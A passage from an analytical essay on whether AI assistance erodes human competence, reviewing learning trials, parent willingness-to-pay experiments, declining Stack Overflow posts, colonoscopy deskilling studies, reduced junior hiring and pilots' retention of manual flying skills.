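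Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, had software engineers learn an unfamiliar programming library with or without an AI assistant. *Using Biometrics to Understand AI-Assisted Coding Performance and its Perception* (2026) reports in its literature review that the AI group scored 17 percent lower on a later test without AI, and that people who delegated everything lost the most. The review also describes a 2026 trial by Sankaranarayanan, in which one group built software with unrestricted AI and another with AI that guided them through the work. Both groups worked equally fast, but when they later had to maintain software without AI, 77 percent of the unrestricted group failed, compared with 39 percent of the guided group. Because both groups had AI, the trial measures the effect of guidance.

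There is little evidence on people already at work. Most workplace trials measure output while workers are using the AI, so they wouldn't detect whether a worker had forgotten how to do the job. Contractor and Reyes found only a few studies on learning at work, and their results were mixed. For example, *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) found that AI helped customer-support agents learn.

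Nearly all these trials also involve people learning something new. Enfeeblement includes the loss of skills people already have, and the evidence on that comes mainly from non-randomised comparisons of hospital records before and after AI arrived.

### Why the results differ

Part of the explanation is what people ask the AI to do. Contractor and Reyes used a language model to sort students' chat logs by whether the AI had worked with the students, mostly by explaining things, or had done the work for them. About half of the AI users fell into the first group and a third into the second.

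| | Essay quality, with AI | Essay quality, a week later without AI | Test score, same day | Test score, a week later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI did the work | +0.54 | +0.02 | +0.33 | +0.19 |
| AI explained | +0.05 | +0.22 | +0.44 | +0.29 |

The figures are differences from students without AI, in standard deviations. Students who had AI do the work submitted much better essays on the day, but their advantage had vanished a week later. Most of the other differences are too imprecise to rely on. Students also chose how to use AI, so those who asked for explanations may have been more motivated to begin with. The Turkish trial is stronger evidence on this point because the researchers assigned students to the tutor or the unrestricted model.

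Other trials show the same pattern. Contractor and Reyes pooled 13 randomised experiments and found an average gain of 0.18 standard deviations on tests taken without AI. Losses often came from settings where AI could do the practice for the learner, and gains from designs where it acted as a coach.

Study time matters too, perhaps as much. At Middlebury, students with and without AI both worked for about 33 of the 35 minutes, since there was little else to do in the lab. Students without AI improved by about 26 percentage points and students with AI by about 32. If learning were proportional to time, the AI users would have had to cut their study time by more than about a fifth to learn less than the others. The programming students cut theirs by nearly half on one task.

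Contractor and Reyes similarly caution that their results don't imply widespread use of AI will raise learning overall, because the effect could be positive or negative, depending on what students do with the time they save. *The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (2026), by Strömberg, Lei and Wu, reports a negative effect in Chinese secondary schools, where AI raised homework scores but lowered exam results. The losses were concentrated among students who finished their homework unusually fast and did unusually well on it.

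The tests also measured different things. A good explanation may be enough to answer multiple-choice questions about gene editing a week later, but solving equations or repairing software probably takes practice. The students also differed. At Middlebury, the quarter with the lowest admission-test scores gained only 0.06 standard deviations from AI, while the third quarter gained 0.40. The Turkish and Middlebury trials both used models that have since been replaced, so the results may not carry over to assistants that can do more of the work.

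Benedek and Sziklai suspect that incentives explain most of the disagreement. Middlebury students earned lottery tickets for correct answers on tests without AI, which gave them a reason to learn. In an ordinary course, students can earn a grade by handing in good work even if they didn't do it themselves.

*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) offers some support for this from records of 10,419 users of Codeforces, a programming contest website that doesn't enforce limits on AI. Users whose practice followed a pattern that the paper links to AI use tended to improve more slowly, except those on the rosters for two major competitions where contestants have to work without AI. This is a correlation, and the paper's interpretation is that the competitions select people who use AI to supplement their practice. But a contest without AI also preserves a private reward for skill. In the example of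 1,000 people, everyone drops the skill because AI supplies 8 of the 12 that the skill used to earn, so they have no reason to drop it where AI can't supply the 8.

So some of the loss in these trials is harm that users do to themselves, which a good assistant could prevent for those who want to learn. But it would have fewer mistaken beliefs to correct than one might expect. When Contractor and Reyes asked students how much AI had raised or would have raised their own test scores, those who hadn't used it in the trial guessed 25 percentage points. Those who were given access guessed 3.8, close to the true figure of 5.1. Most students described both ways AI harms learning and ways it helps.

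### Parents who pay to keep up

If Russell's argument is right, people will keep offloading even when they know the harm. *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption* (Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues, 2025) reports the closest test of this, a set of experiments with parents of teenagers aged 13 to 18. The two main experiments had 1,992 participants, recruited online in the United States, Britain and Canada.

Each parent said how much she would pay for a three-month premium subscription to an AI model, worth $60, for her teenager's schoolwork. She answered four times, assuming in turn that 20, 40, 60 and 80 percent of the other teenagers in her state used AI. One in every hundred participants won a prize. A computer drew a random sum of money, and the winner received the subscription if her stated price was higher than that sum and the money if it was lower. This rule gives parents a reason to answer honestly,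 because a parent who overstates her price may get the subscription when she would rather have the money.

In the first experiment, with 993 American parents, the average price rose by $1.83 for every 10-percentage-point increase in AI use among other teenagers. That implies a price of about $17 when 20 percent of them use AI and $28 when 80 percent do, a rise of more than 60 percent.

Before the parents named their prices, the researchers told all of them that AI improves writing and language work while students are using it. They also told a random half that high-school students with access to AI later scored nearly 20 percent lower when they no longer had it, a figure rounded up from the Turkish study. This information lowered those parents' estimates of AI's effect on cognitive skills by about 16 percentage points relative to the other parents, or 0.43 standard deviations (0.44 in one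 passage of the working paper).

But the average price fell by only 36 cents, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.747). The data don't rule out a fall of up to about $2.50. The warning did raise the share of parents who would prefer that no student could use AI, from 44 to 57 percent.

Knowing about the harm changed how parents would vote but had almost no effect on what they bought, which is close to what we would expect in a collective action problem. This result also fits the earlier point that honest information may do more through politics than through private choices.

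However, the finding that information does not change demand is less robust than the other findings. The second experiment, with 999 parents, left out the sentence about AI's short-term benefits.

| | Experiment 1: parents also heard about benefits | Experiment 2: no mention of benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Average price without the warning | $22.88 | $22.49 |
| Change in price after the warning | −$0.36 | −$4.22 |
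| Rise per 10 points of use by others, without the warning | $1.83 | $2.09 |
| Rise per 10 points of use by others, with the warning | $1.83 | $1.41 |

In the second experiment, the warning cut the price by almost a fifth. It also weakened the response to other teenagers' use by a third, so it reduced demand most where the pressure to keep up should have been strongest. Bursztyn and colleagues suggest that parents think less about falling behind when nobody has just reminded them of the benefits. That is plausible, but it would mean the result depends on what parents have recently heard, and in real life they hear about both the warnings and the benefits.

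*Social dynamics of AI adoption in parents' educational decisions* (Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues, 2026), the journal version, reports further experiments. A stronger warning, based on a policy report, did lower the average price, but parents still paid more when more teenagers used AI. When each parent saw only one scenario, the average was $17.98 with 20 percent of teenagers using AI and $26.02 with 80 percent, a rise of 45 percent. This rise is smaller than in the main experiment, but it is hard to explain as an effect of asking the same parent four times.

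Another explanation is that parents may take other people's use as a sign that the product is good. If so, higher use by others should reduce parents' support for a ban and raise their opinion of the product. Two experiments, with 200 and 674 parents, found no significant change in support for a ban, and the larger one also found no significant change in perceived quality. The smaller one could easily have missed an effect of 10 percentage points.

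Some details make the evidence for a trap weaker than the headline numbers suggest.

- Only about half the people who started the survey understood how the prize worked, and the researchers excluded the rest.
- The prize depended on the scenario closest to actual use in the parent's state. In nearly every state or region more than 70 percent of teenagers already used AI, so in practice only the answer for 80 percent had money behind it. Parents didn't know that, and they thought all four scenarios were fairly likely.
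- The subscription was an upgrade. More than 90 percent of the teenagers had already used AI tools, so parents were pricing better access, not deciding whether their child would use AI at all.
- The question about a ban cost nothing to answer. A warning may shift a free opinion more easily than a price.

Parents' reasons were also mixed. In the first experiment, 458 of the 993 parents said both that they would prefer a world without student AI and that their own child used it. Asked why, 20 percent mentioned pressure from what others were doing. This was the most common answer, and Bursztyn and colleagues treat the figure as a lower bound. But about a quarter said either that they allowed only limited use or that they allowed use outside schoolwork, and those parents don't really contradict themselves.

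### Rank and shared competence

Even if all of these parents are caught in a trap, it is a different one from the trap Russell describes. The parents compete for relative position. A child's place in the class or at a university depends on how she does compared with others, so one child's gain is another's loss. Economists call the effect on the others a positional externality. By contrast, the shared stock of competence is a public good, and when someone lets a skill lapse, other people lose a benefit that doesn't depend on ranking.

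The model in the working paper contains both effects. A parent buys AI for her child if the short-term gain exceeds the child's own long-term loss of skill plus the price. She would also prefer a ban if

short-term gain < own loss + price + rank + shared skill

where "rank" is what her child loses in standing when other children use AI and she doesn't, and "shared skill" is what her child loses when all the other children become less capable. Suppose that the gain is 9, the child's own loss is 5 and the price is 2. The parent buys, because 9 is more than 7. She would also welcome a ban if rank and shared skill together are worth more than 2. It makes no difference to her answers whether rank is worth 3 and shared skill nothing, or the other way round.

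Whether demand for AI rises as more teenagers use it helps to tell these explanations apart. In the example of 1,000 people, a person gains 5.95 by dropping the skill however many others keep it, so demand would not rise with other people's use. Among the parents it did rise, as competition for rank predicts. In the model by Acemoglu and colleagues, demand could rise for another reason, because learning becomes less beneficial once shared knowledge has declined. But that decline takes years, so it can hardly explain what someone will pay for a three-month subscription.

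The two problems also call for different agreements. If every child in a class uses AI, the ranking stays roughly the same, but each child loses some skill. The children competing for the same places could end this among themselves, for instance through a school-wide limit. An agreement in one school would do little for a society that is running short of engineers, because an engineer's skill mostly benefits people she doesn't know.

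A tutor that left children's skills intact would make the race for rank nearly harmless, because everyone could use it and lose only the money they paid for it. Parents seem to recognize this. In one of the later experiments, 56 percent supported banning an app that solves mathematics problems, while 39 percent supported banning a structured tutor, although parents were willing to pay more for either product when other teenagers used it. A tutor would do less for shared competence if the skill were no longer worth the effort of learning, because people would have little reason to choose the tutor over the app.

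Competition for rank damages a skill only when the ranking rewards work that AI can do. It can protect the skill when an exam or contest excludes AI, because rivals then have a strong reason to practise without it, and society gains skilled people as a by-product.

The protest at Corvinus University shows this kind of competition outside an experiment. The point scheme had already equalised the two groups' average grades, but students objected that the AI group could spend the hours it saved on other subjects and so compete better for stipends. When the university decided to apply one rule to everyone, Benedek and Sziklai argued for banning AI. The legal department preferred to allow it, arguing that the university had to restore the perception of fairness. Either rule would have treated students equally, but the university chose to allow AI, which gave them less reason to learn.

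The experiments with parents largely don't test Russell's version of the problem. The warning described a harm to the user's own skill, so the experiments don't show how parents would respond if they knew that their child's use of AI harmed other people. They also don't include anyone who, without facing any rivals, gives up a skill because it is no longer worth keeping.

### What a trial of individuals holds fixed

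No trial that randomises individuals can measure a society's stock of competence. The 17 percent loss in Turkey is an average over students. Suppose the same average held for all 1,000 people in the example. If every keeper's contribution fell by 17 percent, each person would lose 8.5 of the common benefit of 50, slightly more than the 8 that AI supplies. But if 170 people lost the skill entirely, the other 830 lost nothing, and fifty keepers were enough to maintain the common benefit, the society would lose none of that benefit.

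A trial also leaves everyone outside it unchanged. Students who learn less with AI still have teachers who trained without it, textbooks that other people wrote and classmates who can explain things. If all of society adopted AI at once, the quality of teaching, textbooks and help from classmates would decline, including for the control group.

The model by Acemoglu and colleagues shows how misleading the comparison could be. In the earlier illustration, people had a payoff of 0.42 before AI. With AI advice at an accuracy of 4, their payoff eventually settled at 0.39 because shared knowledge had run down. If researchers then ran a trial that withheld AI from a few people at random, the same equations would give those people a payoff of about 0.24, since they would have neither the advice nor the knowledge that earlier generations could draw on. The researchers would correctly conclude that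 AI raises a person's payoff by about 60 percent, even though everyone was better off before it arrived.

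## Field data from professions, entry-level jobs and public knowledge sites

Evidence that a shared stock of competence is shrinking has to come from whole populations, such as the users of a website, the doctors at a group of clinics or a country's young workers. AI was not randomly assigned in these populations, so other changes in the same years can look like effects of AI. Most of the data also count posts or jobs, which contribute to a society's competence but don't measure what people can do.

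### Questions that programmers no longer post

Stack Overflow, where programmers answer one another's questions in an archive anyone can read, resembles the public pool in the model by Acemoglu and colleagues. A programmer who asks an AI model instead may get an equally good answer, but the exchange stays private, so the next person with the same problem can't find it.

The first evidence that ChatGPT was reducing public knowledge sharing on a large scale came from del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2023), in *Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?* They compared activity on Stack Overflow with that on similar Russian and Chinese sites, whose users had limited access to ChatGPT, and on mathematics forums, because ChatGPT was then poor at mathematics. Weekly posts on Stack Overflow fell 16 percent relative to these sites, and the researchers attributed this relative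 fall to ChatGPT. The 2024 journal version, *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms*, puts the fall at 25 percent within six months.

Posts fell most for the most widely used programming languages, on which the model had the most training data. A general loss of interest in the site would not easily explain this pattern. Users voted on the remaining posts much as they had before, so the decline was not limited to poor or repetitive questions.

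*Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT* (Lyu et al., 2025) compared articles that resemble ChatGPT's output with articles that do not. Among new and popular articles, editing and viewing fell more for those that resemble ChatGPT's output. The drop in viewing could later leave Wikipedia with fewer editors, since it presumably recruits its volunteers from its readers.

By themselves, declines of this size would do little damage in the model of knowledge collapse. If posts were the only source of new general knowledge in the earlier illustration and fell permanently by 25 percent, general knowledge, X, would settle at about 0.91 instead of 1. People would then get the common number right 66 percent of the time instead of 68. The large losses in the model occur when contributions nearly stop.

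We can't tell from a fall in posts whether programmers know less. A programmer may learn as much from an AI model's answer as from a stranger's reply, in which case the fall harms only the public record. Old answers also stay online and lose value only as the software they describe changes.

The knowledge may also move from public sites to AI providers. If a provider trains its next model on users' conversations, a fix that one programmer works out with the AI can reach other users through that model. But the knowledge then belongs to the provider, and people who don't use its product can't draw on it. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues worry that both people and future models would have less open data to learn from.

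### Colonoscopy on days without AI

The evidence from medicine is more direct because hospitals record how well doctors perform. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. AI tools mark suspicious spots on the screen as the doctor works.

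Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced such a tool at the end of 2021. The centres were in a trial in which the tool switched on or off automatically depending on the date, so doctors who regularly used AI also carried out some examinations without it. The researchers compared these with examinations from the three months before the tool arrived, leaving out the first 100 examinations at each centre after its introduction.

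The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 27.6 years of experience. Before they started using AI, they found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4 percent). Afterwards, on days without AI, they found adenomas in 145 of 648 (22.4 percent). This is a fall of 6 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5. Adjusting for the patients' age and sex hardly changed the result.

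Several details suggest caution about the cause.

- Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the study. This freed the centres to take more patients from the waiting list, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, counting those with AI. Patients who had been waiting may have been less urgent cases with fewer adenomas. The records give no reason for the examination in 37 percent of cases.
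- On days with AI, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3 percent of patients. That is still below the rate without AI before the tool arrived, although AI raises detection by about 8 points in randomised trials. Either the doctors' own vigilance had dropped by more than the tool could make up for, or the later patients had less to find.
- The number of advanced adenomas per examination stayed the same (0.062 before and 0.063 after), so the loss seems to concern less serious growths.
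- The decline was uneven. The five women among the doctors carried out about a quarter of the later examinations without AI, but they account for about two-thirds of the shortfall. The two centres with the highest rates at the start fell furthest, which Budzyń and colleagues say could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually good results to be followed by more ordinary ones.

In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, likewise warned against concluding that AI alone caused the fall.

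If the fall is real, it is also an example of the misleading comparison described at the end of the last section. During the later period, doctors' adenoma detection rate was 25.3 percent with AI and 22.4 percent without it. A randomised trial in that period would have shown a gain of about 3 points from AI, although the same doctors had found more adenomas before it arrived. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI in this way.

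### Attempts to repeat the finding

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies in three stages: before AI, with AI, and after its removal. Mori also worked on the Polish study. Seven of the doctors were inexperienced, defined as having performed between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies. The study measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, judged by eye, so its detection rates are not directly comparable with the Polish ones.

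| | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced doctors | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% (on days without AI) |
| Norway, experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% (after removal) |
| Norway, inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% (after removal) |

The Norwegian trial found no significant change between the first stage and the last in either group, but its sample was too small to be conclusive. The researchers planned for enough examinations to detect a 5-point change in the two groups combined, but not in each group separately. For the experienced doctors, the result is compatible with a rate after AI of about 23 to 31 percent. If we treat the two measures as alike, a true fall of 2 to 5 points among experienced doctors would fit both studies.

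The experienced Norwegian doctors also didn't find more with AI than without it. Some doctors in the trial disliked the tool, especially its sound signal. People who hardly rely on a tool are unlikely to lose a skill to it, so this group may not be a good test of skill loss.

The inexperienced doctors did rely on the AI, and their rate dropped back once it was removed. Pedersen and colleagues had expected them to keep what they gained with it. Their third stage took place on average 17 months after the first, and doctors at that point in their careers would normally be improving. After adjustment, their rate ended up about where it started, which could mean that AI neither taught nor harmed them, or that some harm cancelled out ordinary learning. Three of the seven also performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last stage.

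Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two studies may have found different results because the Polish doctors were switching between days with and without AI, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. The Polish decline may therefore be a lapse of attention that ends once doctors stop using AI altogether. If so, the ability would return with practice, which would help maintain a reserve of skill. This would be less reassuring in an outage, when doctors would have to work without AI immediately and would not have weeks to readjust.

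A three-year study by Okumura and colleagues at a Japanese hospital points the same way. It covered 53 doctors and 4,712 colonoscopies and was not randomised, according to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026). On examinations without AI, doctors who were already good at finding adenomas kept improving, while the weaker ones did not change significantly. But the improvement could have come from three years of experience alone, and the study can't show how much faster the doctors would have improved without AI.

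The letter *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026) points out another pattern in the Japanese data. Without AI, doctors found large adenomas and cancers more often, and the rate of invasive cancer was more than twice as high. The letter suggests that the tool draws doctors' attention to trivial growths. Patients were not randomly assigned, however, so more serious cases may have ended up in the rooms without AI. Even if the letter is right, this harm occurs while doctors are using AI and is not a loss of skill.

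Training with AI from the start may even help doctors. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who trained with AI had better results in later colonoscopies, but the study used past records of only six doctors. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling in only one study, the Polish one.

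Some doctors also reject the word deskilling. In a letter published under the same title as the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) call the change "skill reallocation". When a tool reliably takes over part of a task, doctors practise that part less and can attend to others, such as inspecting the folds of the bowel that the camera easily misses. They argue that this is harmless as long as hospitals preserve the abilities people need when the tool fails or misleads them. This account is reasonable, but the Polish data contain no sign that anything else improved. In reply, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori described their work as "hypothesis-generating" and called for trials to test whether the effect is real.

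### Firms that draw on a pool others fill

A profession can lose competence even if none of its members gets worse, because experts retire and have to be replaced. Nolan Lovett's *The Tragedy of the Cognitive Commons* (2026), a different paper from Kallel and El Louadi's appraisal of the same title, treats replacing them as a collective action problem. The "cognitive commons" is a profession's pool of deep expertise. Firms hire from it, consult it and depend on regulators who come from it, whether or not they trained anyone themselves.

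Even before AI, economists expected firms to train too few people. What a software engineer or financial analyst learns in her first job is useful to every employer in the field, so a firm that trains her may lose her to a competitor. In practice, firms trained many beginners because they needed someone to do the simple work, and the beginners learned by doing it. Lovett calls this "accidental alignment". AI can now do that work, which removes the reason to hire beginners.

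Suppose, as an invented example, that a junior engineer costs a firm 50 in wages and supervision, and that once trained she is worth 60 more than her salary to whichever firm employs her. Half of all juniors leave after training, so the firm that trains her can expect only 30 of that 60. If her work as a junior is worth another 30, the firm expects 60 in total and hires her. Once AI can do that work for almost nothing, the firm expects only 30, less than the 50 she costs, and stops hiring juniors. For all firms taken together, training her would still be worth 10 more than it costs, because one of them would get the full 60.

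Firms don't notice a shortage at first, because the experienced people they hire today learned their work 5 to 20 years ago, when other firms paid to train them. If firms began cutting junior jobs in 2023, Lovett expects the effect on the supply of experienced workers to appear between 2030 and 2045. Until then, firms that cut junior jobs have lower costs than firms that keep training.

Wages probably correct part of the problem. If experts become scarce, firms will compete for them and their salaries will rise, so a beginner who expects this could accept lower pay while she learns. In the example, she would only have to accept 20 less. Lovett doesn't discuss this possibility. But many beginners can't afford to work for much less, and AI may also be able to do the expert's job by the time they qualify. Higher salaries also don't pay experts for what they contribute to people outside the firm.

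Lovett does not claim that every occupation is at risk. The argument applies under these conditions:

1. AI does the tasks through which beginners used to learn. Nursing and the building trades are less vulnerable, because people learn them largely through physical practice.
2. People can't easily learn the same things outside work, for example at university.
3. Firms share a pool of experts from which they can't exclude one another, and the pool shrinks if nobody refills it.

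The argument also assumes that AI still needs human oversight, as does the example of 1,000 people. Lovett writes that if AI became fully reliable on its own, the problem would change from a loss of expertise to a loss of jobs.

Among occupations that meet the conditions, Lovett expects five factors to determine how vulnerable they are. The risk is higher when AI can do more of a beginner's tasks and when firms can easily split the work into separate pieces. It is lower when regulation is strict, when mistakes have visible and catastrophic consequences, and when professional associations are strong enough to enforce training standards. On this basis, software engineering, financial analysis and legal research are more vulnerable than medicine and engineering. Yet the clearest sign of individual skill loss, in colonoscopy, comes from medicine, which Lovett considers relatively well protected.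 Rules that make hospitals train new doctors don't stop experienced doctors from relying on a tool.

Lovett makes an argument about checking similar to Meng's. Anyone with some experience of AI can spot obvious errors and inconsistencies, but noticing a plausible mistake takes knowledge of the subject, which people get from struggling with problems themselves. If so, firms that save money by dropping juniors still need people who were once juniors to tell them when the AI is wrong.

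The paper says that experiments and clinical data establish a gap between what people can do with AI and what they can do alone, although the Norwegian trial makes this less clear for colonoscopy. But it describes the decline of whole professions as a prediction, "not an observed outcome", and Lovett adds that the pool of experts remains healthy in most professions today.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

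The best early test of the prediction is whether firms are hiring fewer beginners. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), on which Lovett relies, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen analysed American payroll records for 3.5 to 5 million workers a month. In the occupations most exposed to AI, the relative employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by 16 percent between October 2022 and September 2025, after controlling for changes that affected whole firms. Employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the same occupations grew by more than 8 percent. In less exposed occupations, employment grew at similar rates in all age groups. The losses were concentrated where AI does the work itself rather than assisting a person.

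In an August 2026 update, whose title begins "No Widespread Displacement", the same economists put employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs 19 percent below that of their peers. The effect is confined to this age group in some occupations.

Lovett's argument predicts this pattern, since firms keep the experts and stop hiring their successors. But other explanations, such as remote work, predict something similar. The jobs most exposed to AI are mostly desk jobs that can also be done from home, and a firm whose senior staff work remotely may be reluctant to hire beginners who need supervision. If remote work is the cause, young people should also be losing ground in jobs that can be done from home but that AI does badly, and the decline should have begun before late 2022. Controlling for changes that affect whole firms doesn't rule out this explanation, because remote work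 would affect beginners more than experienced staff within the same firm.

If employers hire fewer beginners now, there will be fewer experts in fifteen years, whether the cause is remote work or AI. The cause matters more for choosing a remedy.

Wu reported in September 2026 that graduate unemployment had not spiked. That counts against a general collapse of work for young people, but it is compatible with a gap in jobs exposed to AI. A graduate who can't find work as a programmer may become a teacher or a salesperson and never appear in the unemployment figures. This may be a good outcome for her, but the profession has still lost someone who would have learned to program. Testing Lovett's argument requires data on how many people are learning each skill, which the unemployment rate doesn't measure.

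Lovett cites a Danish study by Humlum and Vestergaard that found no effect of generative AI on workers' earnings or recorded hours in the first two years. But averages over all workers could hide an effect on beginners, who are a small group, and Denmark may differ from the United States.

Even a lasting gap would shrink a profession slowly. If careers last 40 years and each year's intake is 19 percent smaller than before, the profession shrinks by about half a percent a year, or less than 5 percent in the first ten years. If a person needs 15 years to become an expert, the number of experts doesn't change for the first 15 years. So a healthy supply of experts in 2026 is weak evidence about whether Lovett is right.

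### Testing what people can do

Measuring the stock of competence directly would mean testing a random sample of everyone who entered a profession in a given year, without letting them use AI. The sample should be random because people who volunteer for a test, or who choose not to use AI, probably differ from the rest. Repeating the same test with each new cohort at the same career stage would show whether later entrants can do less than earlier ones could.

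Lovett proposes several measures of this kind. One is the accuracy of practitioners' work without AI, broken down by when they entered the profession and how long they have used AI. Another is how often people catch errors researchers have planted in AI output. Lovett expects a decline in the number of experts to become visible only over 10 to 20 years, while failures to catch errors might increase sooner.

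Some professions already test people without AI when they qualify, but these exams are a poor substitute for field data. Because they exclude people who fail, the standard among those who pass can hold steady while fewer people pass. They also don't measure what people can still do after ten years of working with AI.

A useful measure would need to combine the number of skilled people with their ability. If a fifth fewer people enter a profession and each can do a fifth less unaided, their total unaided ability falls by 36 percent, but a study of only jobs or only test scores would find a 20 percent fall. Where a few dozen skilled people are enough, it is more useful to count how many score above the level the task requires.

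The timing of the test also matters. If the Polish decline was a temporary lapse, doctors tested on their first day without AI would do worse than doctors tested a month later. A first-day test measures how well a hospital would cope with a sudden loss of AI, but a later test is needed to find out whether the skill has survived. A society that could retrain its experts in a few weeks has lost much less than one whose experts have to start again.

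People can also have an ability and not use it. Lovett describes an experiment by Vicente and Matute in which 80.7 percent of participants noticed errors in an AI's recommendations, but participants kept following them. Lovett takes this to mean that they lacked the knowledge to say what was wrong, but they may equally have trusted the AI more than themselves. A test that only asked people to spot errors would have given most of these participants a good score.

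Tests of this kind are feasible for large professions. Researchers would need about 1,250 people from each cohort to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in the pass rate from 30 to 25 percent. That is a small share of a country's programmers, but more than the number of people who enter many specialised fields in a year. People who learned their work before late 2022 are the most useful comparison group because they can still show what a profession could do without AI. But more of them use AI every year, and once they do, researchers can no longer measure the skills they had before.

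## Historical cases of skills kept up after machines replaced them

Airlines, navies and weapons laboratories have had to decide whether people should keep practising a skill once it was no longer in everyday use. Some of these decisions are decades old, so we can see what happened to the skills.

### Flying by hand

On a modern airliner, an autopilot holds the heading and altitude, an autothrottle sets engine power, and a flight management computer follows a route the pilots entered before departure. Officials at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American airlines, estimate that pilots use such systems 90 percent of the time in flight. The estimate appears in *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016), an audit of the FAA by the U.S. Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General, and no industry-wide data exist to check it. Pilots still have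 to be able to take over when the equipment fails.

Some parts of manual flying skill last better than others. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) put 16 working Boeing 747 pilots in a simulator and removed the automation in stages. The pilots had lost little of their hand-flying skill. When they flew an arrival without the autopilot or the display that tells pilots how to move the controls, they strayed off course once in 48 assignments.

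The pilots did worse when they also had to do mental work that the computer normally handles, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or noticing that an instrument had failed. None of them ever practised navigating by radio beacons alone. When they had to, they missed 5 of 32 assigned altitudes by more than 300 feet, and those misses averaged almost 4,700 feet. They were thinking about something other than the flight 20 percent of the time with the autopilot on, and 7 percent of the time when they flew with the least help. Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots keep the mental skills only if they actively follow what the automation is doing.

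The pilots were volunteers averaging nearly 18,000 flying hours, and all had trained thoroughly without automation at the start of their careers. We therefore can't infer from the study how well a pilot who had relied on automation from the beginning would cope without it.

In a January 2013 safety alert, *Manual Flight Operations*, the FAA reported that pilots were making more handling errors and encouraged airlines to give them chances to fly by hand, but did not require it. Three years later, the Office of Inspector General found that the FAA had never checked whether pilots were flying by hand more often as a result. Of the nine randomly chosen airlines the auditors visited, only two analysed how much their pilots used the autopilot. Another two discouraged hand-flying in normal conditions. One of these allowed it only in "low-threat" environments, where its managers said their pilots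 rarely, if ever, flew.

Pilots had their own reasons to avoid practice. A pilot who examined others for the FAA told the auditors that most of them switched on the autopilot as soon as they could during a graded flight, to reduce the chance of a mistake. Many also seem to overrate themselves. In Michael Gillen's 2010 study *Diminishing Skills?*, which the auditors cite, 30 experienced airline pilots flew with basic instruments only. On a scale where 4 met the FAA's standard, their average scores ran from 2.4 for holding patterns to 3.2 for take-offs, although 80 percent of them said they usually flew by hand below 10,000 feet.

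The FAA also issued binding training requirements in 2013 and gave airlines until 2019 to comply. PBS reported that the crash of a regional airliner near Buffalo in 2009 was part of the reason for the change. According to the eCFR, the online edition of American federal regulations, pilots have to fly a list of manoeuvres by hand in an advanced simulator, including slow flight, recovery from a bounced landing, and an instrument departure and arrival, and repeat them within 24 months. The Flight Safety Foundation lists the added classroom time as two hours for new pilots and 30 minutes at each refresher, which is a small burden for an airline.

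Two years may be too long for the mental part of the skill. Casner and colleagues describe a 1971 experiment in which pilots who stopped flying had lost much of it after four months. Airline pilots keep flying during those two years and have other simulator checks, but in flight they mostly supervise the automation.

The FAA's later advice goes further than its rules. *Manual Flight Operations Proficiency* (2017) urged airlines to let pilots fly whole departures and arrivals by hand from time to time, but warned against quotas with no scientific basis, such as ten hours a month. The warning is sensible, since a pilot two hours short of a quota might fly by hand in bad weather to meet it, but without a number, inspectors have nothing to check. *Flightpath Management* (2022), the agency's fullest guidance, is also not legally binding. It notes that pilots usually fly by hand only during take-off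 and landing, and that well-rehearsed exercises may not measure their real ability. It recommends surprise exercises, such as a hand-flown visual approach from 20 miles out.

The FAA can therefore show that every airline pilot has recently flown a set list of manoeuvres. It is harder to show whether pilots would cope with a failure that is not on the list, because serious accidents are too rare to serve as a measure. FlightGlobal's *FAA to study ‘competency-based’ pilot training methods* reports that in 2026 the agency planned to study assessing pilots on general abilities such as problem solving instead of prescribed tasks, an approach already common outside the United States.

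Compared with the engineer in the earlier sections, an airline keeps much of the benefit of its pilots' skill, because it loses its aircraft and reputation in a crash. Even so, two of the nine airlines discouraged practice.

### Navigating by the stars

Celestial navigation means working out where a ship is by measuring the angles of the sun, moon and stars with a sextant. A skilled navigator can get within about 1.5 miles of the ship's true position, while the Global Positioning System (GPS) is accurate to within feet, according to the Los Angeles Times' *In the era of GPS, Naval Academy revives celestial navigation* (2015).

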